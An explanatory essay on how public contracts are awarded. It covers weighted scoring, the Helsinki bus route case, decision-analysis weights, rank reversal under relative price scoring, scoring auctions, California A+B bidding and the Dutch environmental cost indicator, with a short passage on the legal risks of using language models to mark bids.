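# Algorithmic decision support in public procurement and the limits of quantifying policy objectives

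## How public contracts are awarded and where algorithms enter

Public procurement is the buying of goods, building works and services by governments and other public bodies. It accounts for roughly a third of public spending in most economies, according to Davies and Sanchez-Graells (2025), in *Procurement as Infrastructure*. The buyer, called the contracting authority, normally runs a competition. It publishes what it wants and how it will choose, suppliers submit bids (also called tenders or, in the United States, proposals), and officials compare the bids and award the contract.

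Bids would be easy to compare on price alone, but governments also want their purchases to cut pollution, help small firms and create jobs. To account for these aims, they usually publish a list of award criteria and give each one a weight, meaning its share of the total score. This format suits decision-support software, which summarises, scores or ranks bids while an official makes the award. How much the software changes the process depends on which part of the decision it takes over.

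### A bus route from need to performance

In August 1997 Helsinki's city council decided to open its bus network to competition in steps. A losing bidder for route 62 took its complaint as far as the Court of Justice of the European Communities, so the bids' scores are public in the court's judgment, *Concordia Bus Finland* (2002).

Officials first define the need and write the specification. In Helsinki, a planning unit prepared proposals on routes and service levels, and the call for bids set out routes and timetables in seven lots. A buyer can also address a policy goal at this stage. For route 15, the city required gas-powered buses. For route 62, it left the type of bus open and gave extra points to cleaner and quieter ones. A requirement excludes every operator without gas buses, whatever its price, while points still let an operator with an ordinary fleet win if its price is low enough.

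The authority next screens suppliers. Under the United Kingdom's *Procurement Act 2023*, whose rules on competitive awards took effect in February 2025, an authority must disregard a bid from an "excluded" supplier and may disregard one from an "excludable" supplier. It may also set conditions of participation, which are proportionate tests of a supplier's legal and financial capacity or technical ability. It cannot, for example, require a bus company to have already won a contract from a particular authority.

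Eight bids arrived for route 62. The cheapest earned 86 points, and every other bid earned 86 multiplied by the lowest price and divided by its own. A good fleet could add up to 10 points, with credit for nitrogen oxide emissions below 4 or 2 grams per kilowatt-hour and for noise below 77 decibels. Certified quality and environment programmes earned a few more. HKL, the bus unit of the city's own transport department, came out ahead of two offers from the company later called Concordia. (The certification points below follow by subtraction.)

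| Bid | Price | Fleet | Certification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HKL | 85.75 | 2.94 | 4.00 | 92.69 |
| Concordia, offer B | 86.00 | −1.44 | 4.00 | 88.56 |
| Concordia, offer A | 81.44 | 0.77 | 4.00 | 86.21 |

The cheapest bid, Concordia's offer B, lost to HKL's bid, which the scoring formula implies was only about 0.3% more expensive. HKL would still have won at a price about 5% higher. The points therefore implied a price for better buses, whether or not anyone at the city had calculated it.

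A city committee made the award in February 1998. In many systems, an award is now followed by a standstill period, when losing bidders can object before the contract is signed. The UK Act shortened this period, according to *The Procurement Act 2023*, a guide from the procurement data company Tussell. In US federal competitions, losing bidders have three days from the award notice to request a debriefing. Under *FAR Overhaul*, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) model text for negotiated purchases, the agency should hold the debriefing within five days of the request where practicable.

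Concordia took its case to the Finnish Competition Council, which dismissed it, and then to the Supreme Administrative Court, which referred questions to the Court of Justice. In September 2002, more than four years after the award, the Court of Justice ruled that an authority may use environmental criteria if they are linked to the subject of the contract, do not give the authority unrestricted freedom of choice, are announced in advance, and respect basic principles such as non-discrimination.

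The last stage is performance, when the supplier has to deliver what it promised. HKL earned its 2.94 points for the bus fleet it offered, and it then had to put those buses on the road. According to Tussell, a UK authority that publishes performance indicators for a contract must now assess the supplier against them at least once a year and publish the result.

### The goals, and a conflict between two of them

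Public buyers pursue several goals at once. The Welsh Government's *Procurement Act 2023 guidance assessing competitive tenders* treats the assessment of bids as key to value for money. The Court of Justice described effective competition as a purpose of the EU directives. To protect integrity, American rules prohibit officials from favouring one bidder or revealing a rival's technical solution. On social goals, Lancashire County Council's *Social value under the Procurement Act 2023* points to a duty to "have regard to the importance of maximising public benefit". European treaty law adds environmental protection. Industrial policy often limits who can win. A UK authority may disregard bids from suppliers outside the UK and its treaty partners, and US agencies reserve some competitions for small firms.

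On route 62, the goal of cleaner air was in tension with competition. Helsinki argued that lower emissions would improve residents' health and so save the city money, since health and social care took about half its budget. Concordia replied that only HKL, the city's own operator, could realistically earn the extra points for clean buses. Finland had a single filling station for natural gas, with capacity for about 15 buses, and HKL had ordered 11 gas buses shortly before the call for bids. If Concordia was right, every extra point for clean buses also strengthened HKL's position.

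The judges did not accept that this made the criteria unlawful. They noted that the criteria were objective and applied to everyone, and that Concordia had itself won route 15, where gas buses were compulsory. The ruling settled what Helsinki was allowed to do, but not how much competition a city should give up for cleaner air. The city's transport bodies kept looking for an answer to that question, and in 2004 they commissioned the survey behind Rosenberg, Erämetsä and Krook's *Consideration of Quality Criteria When Awarding Bus Traffic Contracts*.

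### Five ways to choose a winner

The 1992 directive that applied to Helsinki offered two bases for awarding a contract. Under *lowest price*, the authority compares only prices. According to Mondaq's *Procurement Act 2023 changing landscape issue 7 MAT the new MEAT*, buyers are likely to use lowest price only for the most straightforward awards, probably of fairly low value.

*Lowest price technically acceptable* is a related American method. Officials mark each bid pass or fail on quality, and the cheapest passing bid wins. Agencies outside the Defense Department may use it only under conditions listed in *FAR Overhaul*. The agency must be able to describe its minimum requirements fully, and must expect little or no value from a bid that exceeds them and little or no need for subjective judgement in comparing bids. It should avoid the method where practicable for information technology,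 health care and other knowledge-based services. These conditions also describe fairly well when a machine could safely pick the winner, because the buyer already knows everything it values.

The directive's other basis was the *most economically advantageous tender*, which in practice usually means weighted scoring of the kind Helsinki used. The UK now uses the term *most advantageous tender* for the bid that meets the authority's requirements and best satisfies the award criteria under the published method. Lancashire County Council reads the removal of "economically" as allowing a broader view of value, while Mondaq stresses that price still counts. Under the statute, criteria must be "sufficiently clear, measurable and specific", but an authority can show their relative importance by percentages, by a ranking, or by describing it in another way.

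In a US *tradeoff*, an official called the source selection authority may pay more for a better bid if the expected benefits merit the extra cost. The agency tells bidders in advance whether the non-price factors together are significantly more important than price, about equal to it, or significantly less important, but no formula connects that statement to the result. The official has to explain the choice in writing but does not have to put a number on the benefit. For route 62, the official would have had to write a paragraph on why a cleaner fleet was worth 0.3% more, which would have been easier than justifying a 5% premium.

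Under the fifth method, *highest technically rated with a fair and reasonable price*, an official ranks bids on quality alone and then checks the price of the best one. If the price is fair and reasonable, that bid wins. If not, the official checks the next bid in the ranking.

These American definitions are being rewritten. The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, posted its model text for negotiated purchases in September 2025. Virtually all federal agencies have adopted the model texts, according to the law firm Wiley in *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The Council published a formal proposal in September 2026 and gave no date for a final rule. The older codified text, *Subpart 15.1*, gives a principle for choosing among the methods: price can dominate where the requirement is clear and the risk of failure is small, and technical merit should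 count for more as the requirement becomes less clear or the risk grows.

### Four things people call an algorithm

Arguments about algorithms in procurement often slide between quite different tools.

A *published scoring formula*, such as Helsinki's, turns prices and marks into a total that a losing bidder can check with a pocket calculator. Officials decide beforehand whether clean buses deserve 3 points or 30, and the formula only applies their choice.

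A *decision-analysis model* helps officials decide how much weight to give each criterion. An analyst might ask how much more per year the city would pay for a fleet that emits less than 2 grams of nitrogen oxides instead of 4, ask similar questions about noise and seating, and work out the weights that fit the answers. Officials can dispute the weights before any bid arrives.

A *statistical risk or price model* uses past contracts to make predictions, such as the chance that an operator will fail or the price to expect for a route. It could, for example, flag an abnormally low bid. In the UK, the authority could not disregard the bid on the flag alone. It must first notify the supplier and give it a chance to show that it can perform the contract at that price. If the supplier does so, the authority cannot disregard the bid for being abnormally low.

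A *language model*, the kind of system behind chatbots, can read a bid's written answers and propose marks with reasons, work that the other tools left to people. Anja Beriro, a partner at the law firm Browne Jacobson, advises authorities against automated evaluation unless they have legal support and strong in-house AI expertise. In *AI and procurement*, she argues that an authority has to give the rationale behind each score, and that a losing bidder can more easily challenge an award whose rationale is unclear. Her advice is a judgement about legal risk and doesn't address how accurately such systems mark. She also expects suppliers to use AI to bid more often and in more similar words. If so, the people who mark bids will have more to read and will find the bids harder to tell apart, which makes automated marking more tempting.

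Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reported in late October that no US federal acquisition rule covers the use of AI in bid evaluation. Some European governments have restricted AI tools more generally. Sanchez-Graells cites Irish guidelines that recommend blocking public servants' access to generative AI by default, and Dutch guidance that in principle bars central government from using such tools without a contract where doing so risks breaking the law.

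### Where the discretion sits

Discretion is an official's freedom to choose among lawful options when no rule determines the choice. Awarding a contract by weighted scoring involves at least five human choices, and different software affects each one.

| Choice | On route 62 | Software that could take part |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Price, bus fleet, certified programmes | Language model drafting the tender documents |
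| Weights | 86 points for the lowest price, up to 10 for the fleet | Decision-analysis model |
| Marks for each bid | Mostly thresholds and certificates | Language model for written answers, statistical model for risk |
| Combination of marks | Addition | Scoring formula |
| Award | Decision of a city committee | None, if an official really decides |

In Helsinki, officials exercised nearly all their discretion before they opened a bid, because the points more or less determined the winner once the notice was published. A tradeoff process leaves much more of the choice until the end, when officials know who the bidders are. They can then take account of unexpected features of the bids, but favouritism also becomes easier. A scoring formula therefore moves discretion to whoever sets the weights rather than removing it. Using a language model to mark bids has a less visible effect. Deciding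 how strictly to read a vague criterion takes judgement, and if the software decides, bidders may have no published rule to check the decision against.

People disagree about three things when deciding how far to take scoring and automation in procurement. The first is whether policy goals can be measured well enough to score. Nitrogen oxide emissions can be measured in grams per kilowatt-hour, but a fair chance for outside operators has no obvious unit. The second is whether discretion helps. An official with room to choose can recognise a good operator that the scoring undervalues, but can also steer the contract to a friend or to the city's own bus company. The third is whether human review adds any judgement once software has ranked eight bids and drafted the reasons. An official who reads the ranking and signs it may be assessing the bids or just approving the software's output.

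## The case that policy goals can be measured and priced

Helsinki's points for route 62 implied that the city was willing to pay about 5% more for HKL's buses. Decision analysts, who study choices between options that differ in several respects, think officials should work out a figure like that before they invite bids. They argue that any award that weighs price against clean air puts a price on clean air. If officials don't state that price, they may pay quite different amounts for equally clean air on two contracts in the same week. Once they state it, the council can debate it and bidders can respond to it.

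### Value functions and weights

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the standard method in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Officials give each bid a total value:

V = Σ wᵢvᵢ(xᵢ) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + …

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and xᵢ is the bid's performance on it, such as its price or nitrogen oxide emissions. The value function vᵢ turns that performance into a score from 0, for the worst level officials expect to see, to 1, for the best.

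To find a value function, an analyst might ask officials which emission level lies halfway in value between 7 grams per kilowatt-hour and 2. If they care as much about cutting emissions from 7 to 5 as from 5 to 2, then 5 grams scores 0.5. Under Helsinki's thresholds, a bus emitting 3.9 grams earned points that a bus emitting 4.1 did not, although the two would have done almost the same harm.

Adding up the scores makes sense only if the criteria are *mutually preferentially independent*, meaning that the trade-offs officials would accept among any group of criteria do not depend on how the bid performs on the rest. Suppose a hospital scores scanners on price, failures per year and repair time. Cutting repairs from two days to one is worth a lot if the scanner fails every month, and almost nothing if it fails once in ten years. The amount the hospital should pay for quick repairs therefore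 depends on the failure rate, and a hospital that simply adds the scores will overpay for quick repairs on a reliable machine. The usual remedy is to merge the two criteria into one, expected days out of service. When price and quality are the only criteria, the condition for adding scores is slightly different. It is enough that the amount the buyer would pay for a given improvement in quality does not depend on the starting price.

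Weights are easier to get wrong. Officials tend to read them as statements of importance, but a criterion's influence also depends on how much the bids differ on it. Helsinki gave 86 points for price and at most 10 for the fleet, which would suggest that it cared more than eight times as much about price. HKL's bid and Concordia's two offers, however, were close in price and varied more in their buses, so their scores differed by at most 4.56 points on price and 4.38 on the fleet. Among those three bids, the fleet counted for almost as much as price.

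Analysts therefore ask about swings, meaning moves from the worst level to the best. Say an authority expects bus operators to charge between 10 and 12 million euros a year, with noise between 74 and 80 decibels. Officials imagine a bid that is worst on both counts and decide what price cut would be as good as cutting noise by the full 6 decibels. If they settle on 500,000 euros, the noise swing is worth a quarter of the price swing, so the weights are 20% for noise and 80% for price.

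Now suppose every operator has bought similar buses and the offers will range only from 76 to 75 decibels. If the officials still place the same value on each decibel, the noise swing is worth about 83,000 euros and its weight falls to 4%. If they kept the weight at 20% because they consider noise important, they would be offering 500,000 euros for a single decibel.

A public buyer usually has to publish its weights before it sees any bids, so it cannot use the bids to set the range. It can estimate the range from past contracts and talks with suppliers, set a fixed scale, and then score the bids against it.

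### A losing bid that changes the winner

Many authorities instead score price against the lowest bid received. Local Government Lawyer describes this kind of formula as the most common in British practice, and Helsinki also used it. The formula has an odd property, as a small example shows.

Price counts for 50 points, scored as 50 × lowest price / bid price, and quality counts for 50. Bid A costs 100 and has a quality mark of 30. Bid B costs 130 and has a quality mark of 41. A wins by 80 points to 79.5. A third supplier then offers bid C, which costs 60 and has a quality mark of 5. C comes last, but B now beats A.

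| Bid | Price | Quality | Relative scoring, A and B only | Relative scoring, with C | Fixed scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 | 80.0 | 60.0 | 55.0 |
| B | 130 | 41 | 79.5 | 64.1 | 58.5 |
| C | 60 | 5 | – | 55.0 | 40.0 |

B costs 30 units more than A. When A is the cheapest bid, B loses 11.5 points to A on price, so one quality point is worth about 2.6 units and B's 11 extra quality points are worth slightly less than the 30 extra units. When C is the cheapest, B loses only 6.9 points to A for the same price difference. A quality point is then worth about 4.3 units and B's quality advantage nearly 48, although nobody at the authority decided to value quality more. A less extreme losing bid from C, at 95, would also give B the contract.

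With a fixed scale, such as 50 × (1 − price/200), A scores 55 and B scores 58.5 whether or not C takes part. One point is always worth 4 units of money, so B's extra quality is worth 44 and costs 30. The scale still works if acceptable bids exceed 200. A bid at 240 would score −10 on price, and the ranking would still follow the same exchange rate. But if the authority rounds negative scores up to zero, all bids above 200 tie on price.

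A rule can score each bid independently of the others and still have an exchange rate that varies between bids. *Scoring Auctions with Coarse Beliefs* (2024) lists several rules that buyers use, including one that ranks bids by price divided by quality. B would win under that rule, with or without C. But an extra quality point would be worth 3.3 units of money to A and 12 to C, and a buyer would need some reason to value improvements to poor bids so much more highly.

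Michael Bowsher, a barrister, gave a similar example in Monckton Chambers' *Random Effects of Scoring Price in a Tender Evaluation* (2015). A cheap fourth bid changes the winner by reversing the order of two better, unchanged bids. He adds that the bidder who loses out might argue that the cheap bid was abnormally low and should not count, so the award could depend on a dispute about a bid that nobody wants to accept.

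Buyers often reply that this hardly ever happens. In *Supplier selection with rank reversal in public tenders* (2022), Schotanus, van den Engh and colleagues tested this claim on 303 Dutch tenders, most of them from a buying office that serves six ministries. For each of the 211 tenders with relative price scoring, they checked whether adding an invented losing bid could change the winner. It could in 19% of the tenders without a minimum quality threshold and in 8% of those with one. They also removed the cheapest bid where it had lost. With the formula in the example, this changed the winner in about one tender in 40.

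The 19% counts tenders in which a suitable invented bid could have changed the result, and the invented bids were on average 42% cheaper than the lowest real one. A bid that cheap would be unusual, since the two lowest real prices were within 20% of each other in 60% of the tenders. The removal test uses only bids that suppliers actually made, so it better indicates how often the formula has decided an award. In simulations, the rate rose to nearly 4% when price carried 50–70% of the weight and there was no quality threshold, and it fell almost to zero when prices were tightly clustered. Research for the Swedish Competition Authority, Konkurrensverket (2009), found that reasonable changes in the lowest price were unlikely to affect most awards, but that in many procurements a marginal change in an irrelevant bid could well alter the ranking.

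One award in 40 is still a lot for a flaw that buyers can avoid at no cost. Relative scoring also has a less visible drawback. The value of a quality improvement depends on the lowest price, which bidders can only guess, so Schotanus and colleagues expect them to spend effort on predicting rivals' bids instead of making their best offer. Portugal prohibits the method, while South Africa requires it for scoring price when an authority uses several criteria. Its main advantage is that a buyer can use it without knowing what prices to expect, and Schotanus and colleagues would allow it as an exception in such cases. The Dutch buying office that supplied most of their data now uses it only in exceptional cases.

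Even with a fixed scale, officials must still choose a formula. *A Comparative Study of Formulas for Choosing the Economically Most Advantageous Tender* (Stilger, Siderius and Van Raaij, 2017) examined 38 formulas and found that the choice among them critically affects which bid wins. For a decision analyst, this is a reason to derive the formula from the exchange rate officials want.

### Why rankings alone are not enough

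An authority that distrusts quality marks might instead rank the bids on each criterion and combine the rankings, but Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 limits how well this can work. Arrow proved it about voters, and he and Hervé Raynaud applied it to criteria in *Social Choice and Multicriterion Decision-Making* (1986).

Suppose there are at least three bids and each criterion yields only a ranking. A reasonable method of combining the rankings should meet four conditions:

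- It produces a consistent overall ranking whatever the separate rankings are.
- If every criterion puts A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the criteria order those two bids.
- No single criterion always decides.

Arrow proved that no method meets all four. A contract with three criteria shows how one natural method fails. The bids rank A, B, C on price; B, C, A on quality; and C, A, B on emissions. If the authority compares the bids in pairs and prefers the one that is better on most criteria, every bid loses to another, because A beats B on price and emissions, B beats C on price and quality, and C beats A on quality and emissions.

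Buyers can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. Awarding on lowest price gives up the fourth condition, since price always decides. Adding up rank positions, with two points for first place and one for second, gives up the third, so a losing bid can change the winner, as C did above.

Scores on a common scale can avoid this problem while keeping the spirit of all four conditions, because they include information that rankings leave out. In the worked example, officials know that B is 11 quality points better than A but costs 30 units more, and that a quality point is worth 4 units of money. They can therefore compare the two bids without looking at any others. Amartya Sen showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that this requires more than meaningful gaps within each scale. Gaps on one scale must also be comparable with gaps on another, and officials make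 that comparison when they answer the question about swings. Anyone who thinks that clean air and money are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure both, will reply that the question has no right answer.

Relative price scoring wastes this advantage by making each bid's price score depend on the other bids. The authority already has all it needs in the bids' money prices and quality marks.

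### How a scoring rule changes the bids

The discussion so far has treated bids as fixed. Economists also favour publishing the formula because suppliers then design their bids around it. In a *scoring auction*, the bid with the highest combined score for price and quality wins. Che (1993) modelled one for government purchases in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions*.

Let the score be s(q) − p, where p is the price, q is the quality and s(q) is the amount of money the buyer says that quality is worth. To reach a score t, a firm can charge p = s(q) − t. If supplying the quality costs c(q), its profit is s(q) − c(q) − t, so whatever score it aims for, it earns most by choosing the quality that maximizes s(q) − c(q). If s(q) is the buyer's true valuation, this is also the quality that creates the most value after the firm's costs. Rivals affect only the price a firm bids, so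 it does not have to predict their quality, and the buyer does not have to know any firm's costs.

Che found that a buyer who wants the best deal for itself should announce a valuation somewhat below its true one. High quality gives an efficient firm a bigger advantage over its rivals, and the firm can keep much of that advantage as profit.

Suppose a buyer values quality q at 12q − q²/2. One firm can supply quality at a cost of 2 per unit and its only rival at 4. In a second-score auction, the winner has to match the best score the loser could offer without losing money. If the buyer announces its true valuation, the lower-cost firm offers 10 units of quality and the rival 8. If the buyer instead announces 11q − q²/2, the firms offer 9 and 7, and the outcome changes as follows.

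| | True valuation announced | Lower valuation announced |
|---|---|---|
| Quality supplied | 10 | 9 |
| Price paid | 38 | 34 |
| Winner's profit | 18 | 16 |
| Buyer's gain | 32 | 33.5 |
| Total gain | 50 | 49.5 |

The buyer gives up some quality that was worth more than it cost and gets a better price in return. If the two firms turn out to be equally efficient, competition already removes their profit, and the lower valuation leaves the buyer half a unit worse off. How much the buyer should understate its valuation therefore depends on how much it expects firms' costs to differ.

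When a buyer understates its valuation, the total gain falls, so a government that counts suppliers' profits as part of public welfare should announce its true valuation. Understating also works only if the buyer can commit to the announced rule. Once the bids are in, an official would prefer whichever bid is really best, and bidders who foresee this will ignore the rule. Che shows that a buyer who cannot commit can use only its true valuation. A law that obliges authorities to apply their published criteria lets them commit.

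Che's firms differ in only one respect, but Asker and Cantillon (2008), in *Properties of scoring auctions*, let firms differ in several. For example, one might do basic work cheaply and another make improvements cheaply. They found that for bidding purposes a firm can be summarized by one number, the largest value of s(q) − c(q) it can achieve. They also found that scoring auctions dominate three common alternatives: lowest price technically acceptable, under which firms have no reason to exceed the minimum quality; the "beauty contest", in which the buyer does not announce how it will compare price with quality; and the menu auction, in which each firm offers several combinations of price and quality and the buyer picks one.

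Asker and Cantillon (2010), in *Procurement when price and quality matter*, compared scoring auctions with the best mechanism a buyer could design. Scoring auctions captured a significant part of the buyer's potential gain from that mechanism over a merely efficient auction, while bargaining did less well. This is a strong result for a method that officials can explain on one page, but it comes from a model in which firms compete and the buyer can write quality into a contract.

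Bidders sometimes have to spend money on quality before the award. An architect, for example, has to draw a good design before offering it, and the losing bidders do not get that money back. *Scoring and Favoritism in Optimal Procurement Design* (2024) shows that, under mild conditions, a scoring auction is still the best mechanism that treats bidders alike. But the best scoring rule then depends on the number of bidders, which an authority may not know when it publishes the notice.

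### Road delay in California

Highway departments have put a price on one policy goal, reducing delays to road users. Long repairs delay commuters, but a standard contract gives the contractor no reason to finish before the deadline set by the department's engineers. California's Department of Transportation instead awards some contracts by "A+B" bidding, where A is the price of the work and B is the number of days the contractor asks for. The department multiplies B by a published daily rate, adds A, and gives the contract to the bidder with the lowest total.

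If the rate is $10,000 a day, a firm that bids $5.0 million and 200 days has a total of $7.0 million. Another bids $5.3 million and 150 days, for a total of $6.8 million, and wins. The state pays the winner $5.3 million and, under the contract, charges it for each day it takes beyond 150. The rate is a *shadow price*, a money value for something that has no market price. A department could calculate one from traffic counts. If 30,000 vehicles a day each lose ten minutes, drivers lose 5,000 hours a day. At $12 an hour, each day of roadworks costs them $60,000.

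By Che's argument, a firm will shorten the schedule it bids as long as saving another day costs it less than the daily rate. If the rate equals the harm to road users, firms save exactly the days worth saving.

In *Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives*, Lewis and Bajari (2011) compared A+B contracts with otherwise similar standard ones, using highway projects that the department awarded between 2003 and 2008. Contractors finished the A+B projects 30–40% faster, and the gains to commuters exceeded the increase in procurement costs. Using a model in which firms decide whether to bid and what to offer, Lewis and Bajari estimated that moving every contract from the standard design to an efficient A+B design would have raised welfare by nearly 22% of total contract value, or $1.14 billion.

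The finding on completion times is firmer than the $1.14 billion figure. It comes from projects that contractors built, although the department chose which contracts to award by A+B and may have picked those easiest to speed up. The $1.14 billion figure extends the method to projects that nobody had tried to accelerate, so it depends on the model's estimate of what acceleration would have cost and on the value of commuters' time.

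Contractors might object that the method makes them pay for bad weather. Gao and Zhang, in *Ex-post Uncertainty in Contracting*, treat uncertainty after the auction as inherent in many such contracts. Lewis and Bajari, in *Moral Hazard, Incentive Contracts and Risk*, studied this using daily records of work plans, hours and delays on Minnesota highway contracts. They found evidence of moral hazard, meaning here that contractors' effort depended on what delay would cost them. In their simulations, a more efficient design substantially raised welfare without substantially increasing contractors' risk.

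A daily rate based on drivers' time leaves out some effects. For example, a contractor can finish sooner by working through the night, but the rate does not account for the sleep lost by people who live beside the road. The department can charge for night work or prohibit it, but only if it anticipates the problem.

### Environmental damage in the Netherlands

Unlike delay, which is measured in days, environmental damage involves many quantities. Dutch public buyers use the Environmental Cost Indicator, known by its Dutch initials MKI, to express the damage from a road or bridge as a single price in euros. The Dutch Environmental Database's *Application of the Environmental Cost Indicator (ECI) in Civil Engineering (GWW)* sets out the calculation. The designer lists the project's materials, quantities and processes, looks up the environmental effects of each over its life cycle, from the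 extraction of raw materials to final processing, and converts the different effects into one sum of money. National road, rail and water authorities, provinces and municipalities use the indicator in procurement.

When awarding a contract, the authority typically turns a low indicator into a notional discount on the bid price. For example, one contractor might bid 10.0 million euros with an environmental cost of 0.9 million, and another 10.2 million with an environmental cost of 0.5 million. If the authority gives a discount of one euro for every euro of environmental cost below 1 million, it compares 9.9 million with 9.7 million, awards the contract to the second, cleaner bidder, and pays it the full 10.2 million. If the discount were only 40 cents per euro, the authority would compare 9.96 million with 10.0 million, and the first bidder would win.

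Two exchange rates are involved. The first is built into the indicator and sets, for instance, how a kilogram of carbon dioxide compares with a kilogram of a pollutant that acidifies soil. The authority sets the second, which is how much of its budget it will spend to avoid a euro of damage. If the indicator's money values were exactly right and the authority wanted only to maximise public benefit, the second rate would be one to one.

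Buyers can also choose what the calculation covers, because environmental performance is not a mandatory award criterion, according to the Dutch Environmental Database's *Application of environmental data in procurement*. The database's assessment method allows either a full life-cycle calculation or one that stops at the factory gate. This choice can decide an award, since asphalt that takes more energy to make but lasts twice as long scores worse in a factory-gate calculation and may score better over its whole life.

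Contractors who work for many authorities therefore meet many versions of the same criterion, and some authorities set no environmental requirements at all. The Dutch government's draft *Amendment to the Environmental Management Act* (December 2025) is meant to end this variation. Buyers of roads, bridges, dikes and sewers would have to set standard environmental requirements for the most harmful materials. Above a minimum contract value, they would also have to count environmental performance when they compare bids on price and quality. The explanatory memorandum states that a cleaner contractor could then win at a higher price and so recover its investment in cleaner methods.

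The Dutch indicator is weaker evidence than A+B bidding that pricing a goal works. It shows that authorities can price a complicated goal and use that price to award real contracts. To show that the environment benefited, researchers would have to compare roads built under the indicator with similar roads built without it, as Lewis and Bajari did for completion times.

### Verification and the exchange rate

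In Che's argument, a firm weighs the points it gains from quality against the cost of supplying it. If the buyer cannot check the quality, a firm can promise it without supplying it, so every firm promises the maximum. Completion time is easy to check, because anyone can count the days. Environmental cost is harder. *Protocol berekenen en aantonen MKI-waarde* (2025), from Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch national agency for roads and waterways, sets rules for how contractors must calculate the indicator they bid and demonstrate that it is correct. It is a standard annex to several types of contract, and the 2021 version included a procedure for testing the finished work. The agency's manual for road resurfacing, *Handleiding Gunnen met MKI voor GVO projecten*, also covers requests for changes after the award, which could otherwise let a contractor win with one design and build another.

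Quality marks for written proposals are harder to price. In the worked example, B's 41 might come from an official's impression of a twenty-page plan. A fixed scale would convert that 41 into money at a constant rate, but this would not make the impression more accurate. The argument for pricing is therefore much stronger for days of delay than for "quality of the proposed approach", and many contracts depend heavily on criteria like the latter.

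The method also needs someone with the authority to set the exchange rate. Analysts can estimate what an hour in traffic costs a driver, but they can't decide on the public's behalf that the formula should count drivers' hours but not residents' sleep. A number in the tender documents does not guarantee that anyone made such a decision, since an authority can award preference points to small or local firms without asking what the extra contracts for those firms are worth. Under the Dutch bill, the national government would set the environmental criteria by regulation. An individual authority could depart from them where they were disproportionate to the contract, but would have to justify this in the procurement documents.

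## The case for binding officials with rules and machines

A published exchange rate between price and quality helps a buyer that wants the best bid and can recognise it. Some officials want something else, such as a bribe or a contract for a cousin, and honest officials often disagree about which bid is best. Reformers have concluded from both problems that officials should have as little say as possible once the bids are in.

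### Removing the choice an official could sell

If a road contract would bring the winning firm a profit of 500,000 euros, an official who can pick the winner can sell that choice for up to 500,000 euros. The firm that expects the largest profit will pay the largest bribe, and it may expect a large profit because it plans to lay the asphalt too thin. If the law instead requires the official to award the contract to the lowest sealed bid, the official has nothing to sell at that stage.

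In *Controlling Corruption* (1988), the economist Robert Klitgaard wrote that corruption equals monopoly plus discretion minus accountability. An official has a monopoly if bidders cannot get the contract from anyone else, and is accountable if someone is likely to demand an explanation and punish a bad one. The formula is a rule of thumb, since none of the three quantities has a unit. A country usually has only one buyer of motorways, so a government can do little about monopoly in its own purchasing and must mainly reduce discretion and increase accountability.

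A binding rule takes away an official's choice and makes cheating easier to prove. If an official gives a contract to the second-lowest bidder under a lowest-price rule, anyone who sees the prices knows that something is wrong. Where officials may choose a more expensive bid for its "stronger approach", a prosecutor has to show that the stated reason was not the real one. A rule also protects honest officials, who can truthfully say there is nothing they can do when a minister's friend calls about a tender.

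Binding officials with rules or software makes them more accountable only if outsiders can recompute the result. Outsiders can do this with Helsinki's formula for route 62, but not with software whose workings nobody has published, even if that software takes just as much choice away from the official.

### Judging like cases alike

The argument from consistency applies even where nobody takes bribes. It began with the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which compared the judgements experts form by studying a case with predictions from a formula that combines a few recorded facts. Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies that had used both methods to predict outcomes such as students' grades, parole violations and psychiatric patients' recovery. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

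Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, repeated the exercise with 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. They did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in 6–16%. In the rest, the two methods performed about equally well, so the advantage of formulas is real but moderate. Experts did worse relative to formulas when they had also interviewed the person they were assessing.

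Robyn Dawes looked for the reason in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In one of his examples, graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted the grades of first-year students from ten measures of each student. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Researchers then fitted a formula to each graduate student's predictions, so that it weighted the measures roughly as that person did, but consistently. The average correlation rose to 0.50. The graduate students had evidently lost much accuracy by applying their own standards unevenly. Adding up the ten measures with equal weights did better still, at 0.60.

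That last figure does not carry over to most public contracts. Students with high test scores also tend to have good earlier grades, so changing the weights barely changes their order. But among serious bids, higher quality usually comes with a higher price, so the weights can decide which bid wins.

Contract awards also often lack the kind of result that made these studies possible, one that everyone accepts and researchers can look up. Each student got grades, and each parolee either broke parole or did not. A city that awards a bus route sees only how the winner performs and never learns whether a losing operator would have done better. It may also have no agreed measure of good service and too few similar contracts to learn from. The studies support using a formula to predict which contractors will finish late, because an authority with hundreds of past contracts can check the predictions,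 at least for firms that won. Deciding how much a week's delay should count against a cleaner fleet is not a prediction, so the studies offer little guidance on it.

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) make a version of the argument that does not require agreement on the correct result. They define noise as unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. At an insurance company, underwriters separately priced identical, realistic cases. Two underwriters' quotes typically differed by 55% of their average, as $9,500 and $16,700 do. The company's executives had expected about 10%. This gap revealed a problem without anyone needing to know the correct premium. A contracting authority could run the same test by giving one set of bids to two panels that do not confer.

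Some of the variation it found would be harmless. If the same people mark every bid, a marker's overall harshness doesn't affect which bid wins, but disagreement about how much better one bid is than another can. In the earlier example of fixed-scale scoring, bid B cost 30 units more than bid A and each quality point was worth 4 units, so B wins if its quality lead exceeds 7.5 points. One marker gives A and B 30 and 41 points, and a harsher one gives them 20 and 31. B leads by 11 points in both cases and wins. A third marker gives them 35 and 38, a lead of only 3 points, so A wins.

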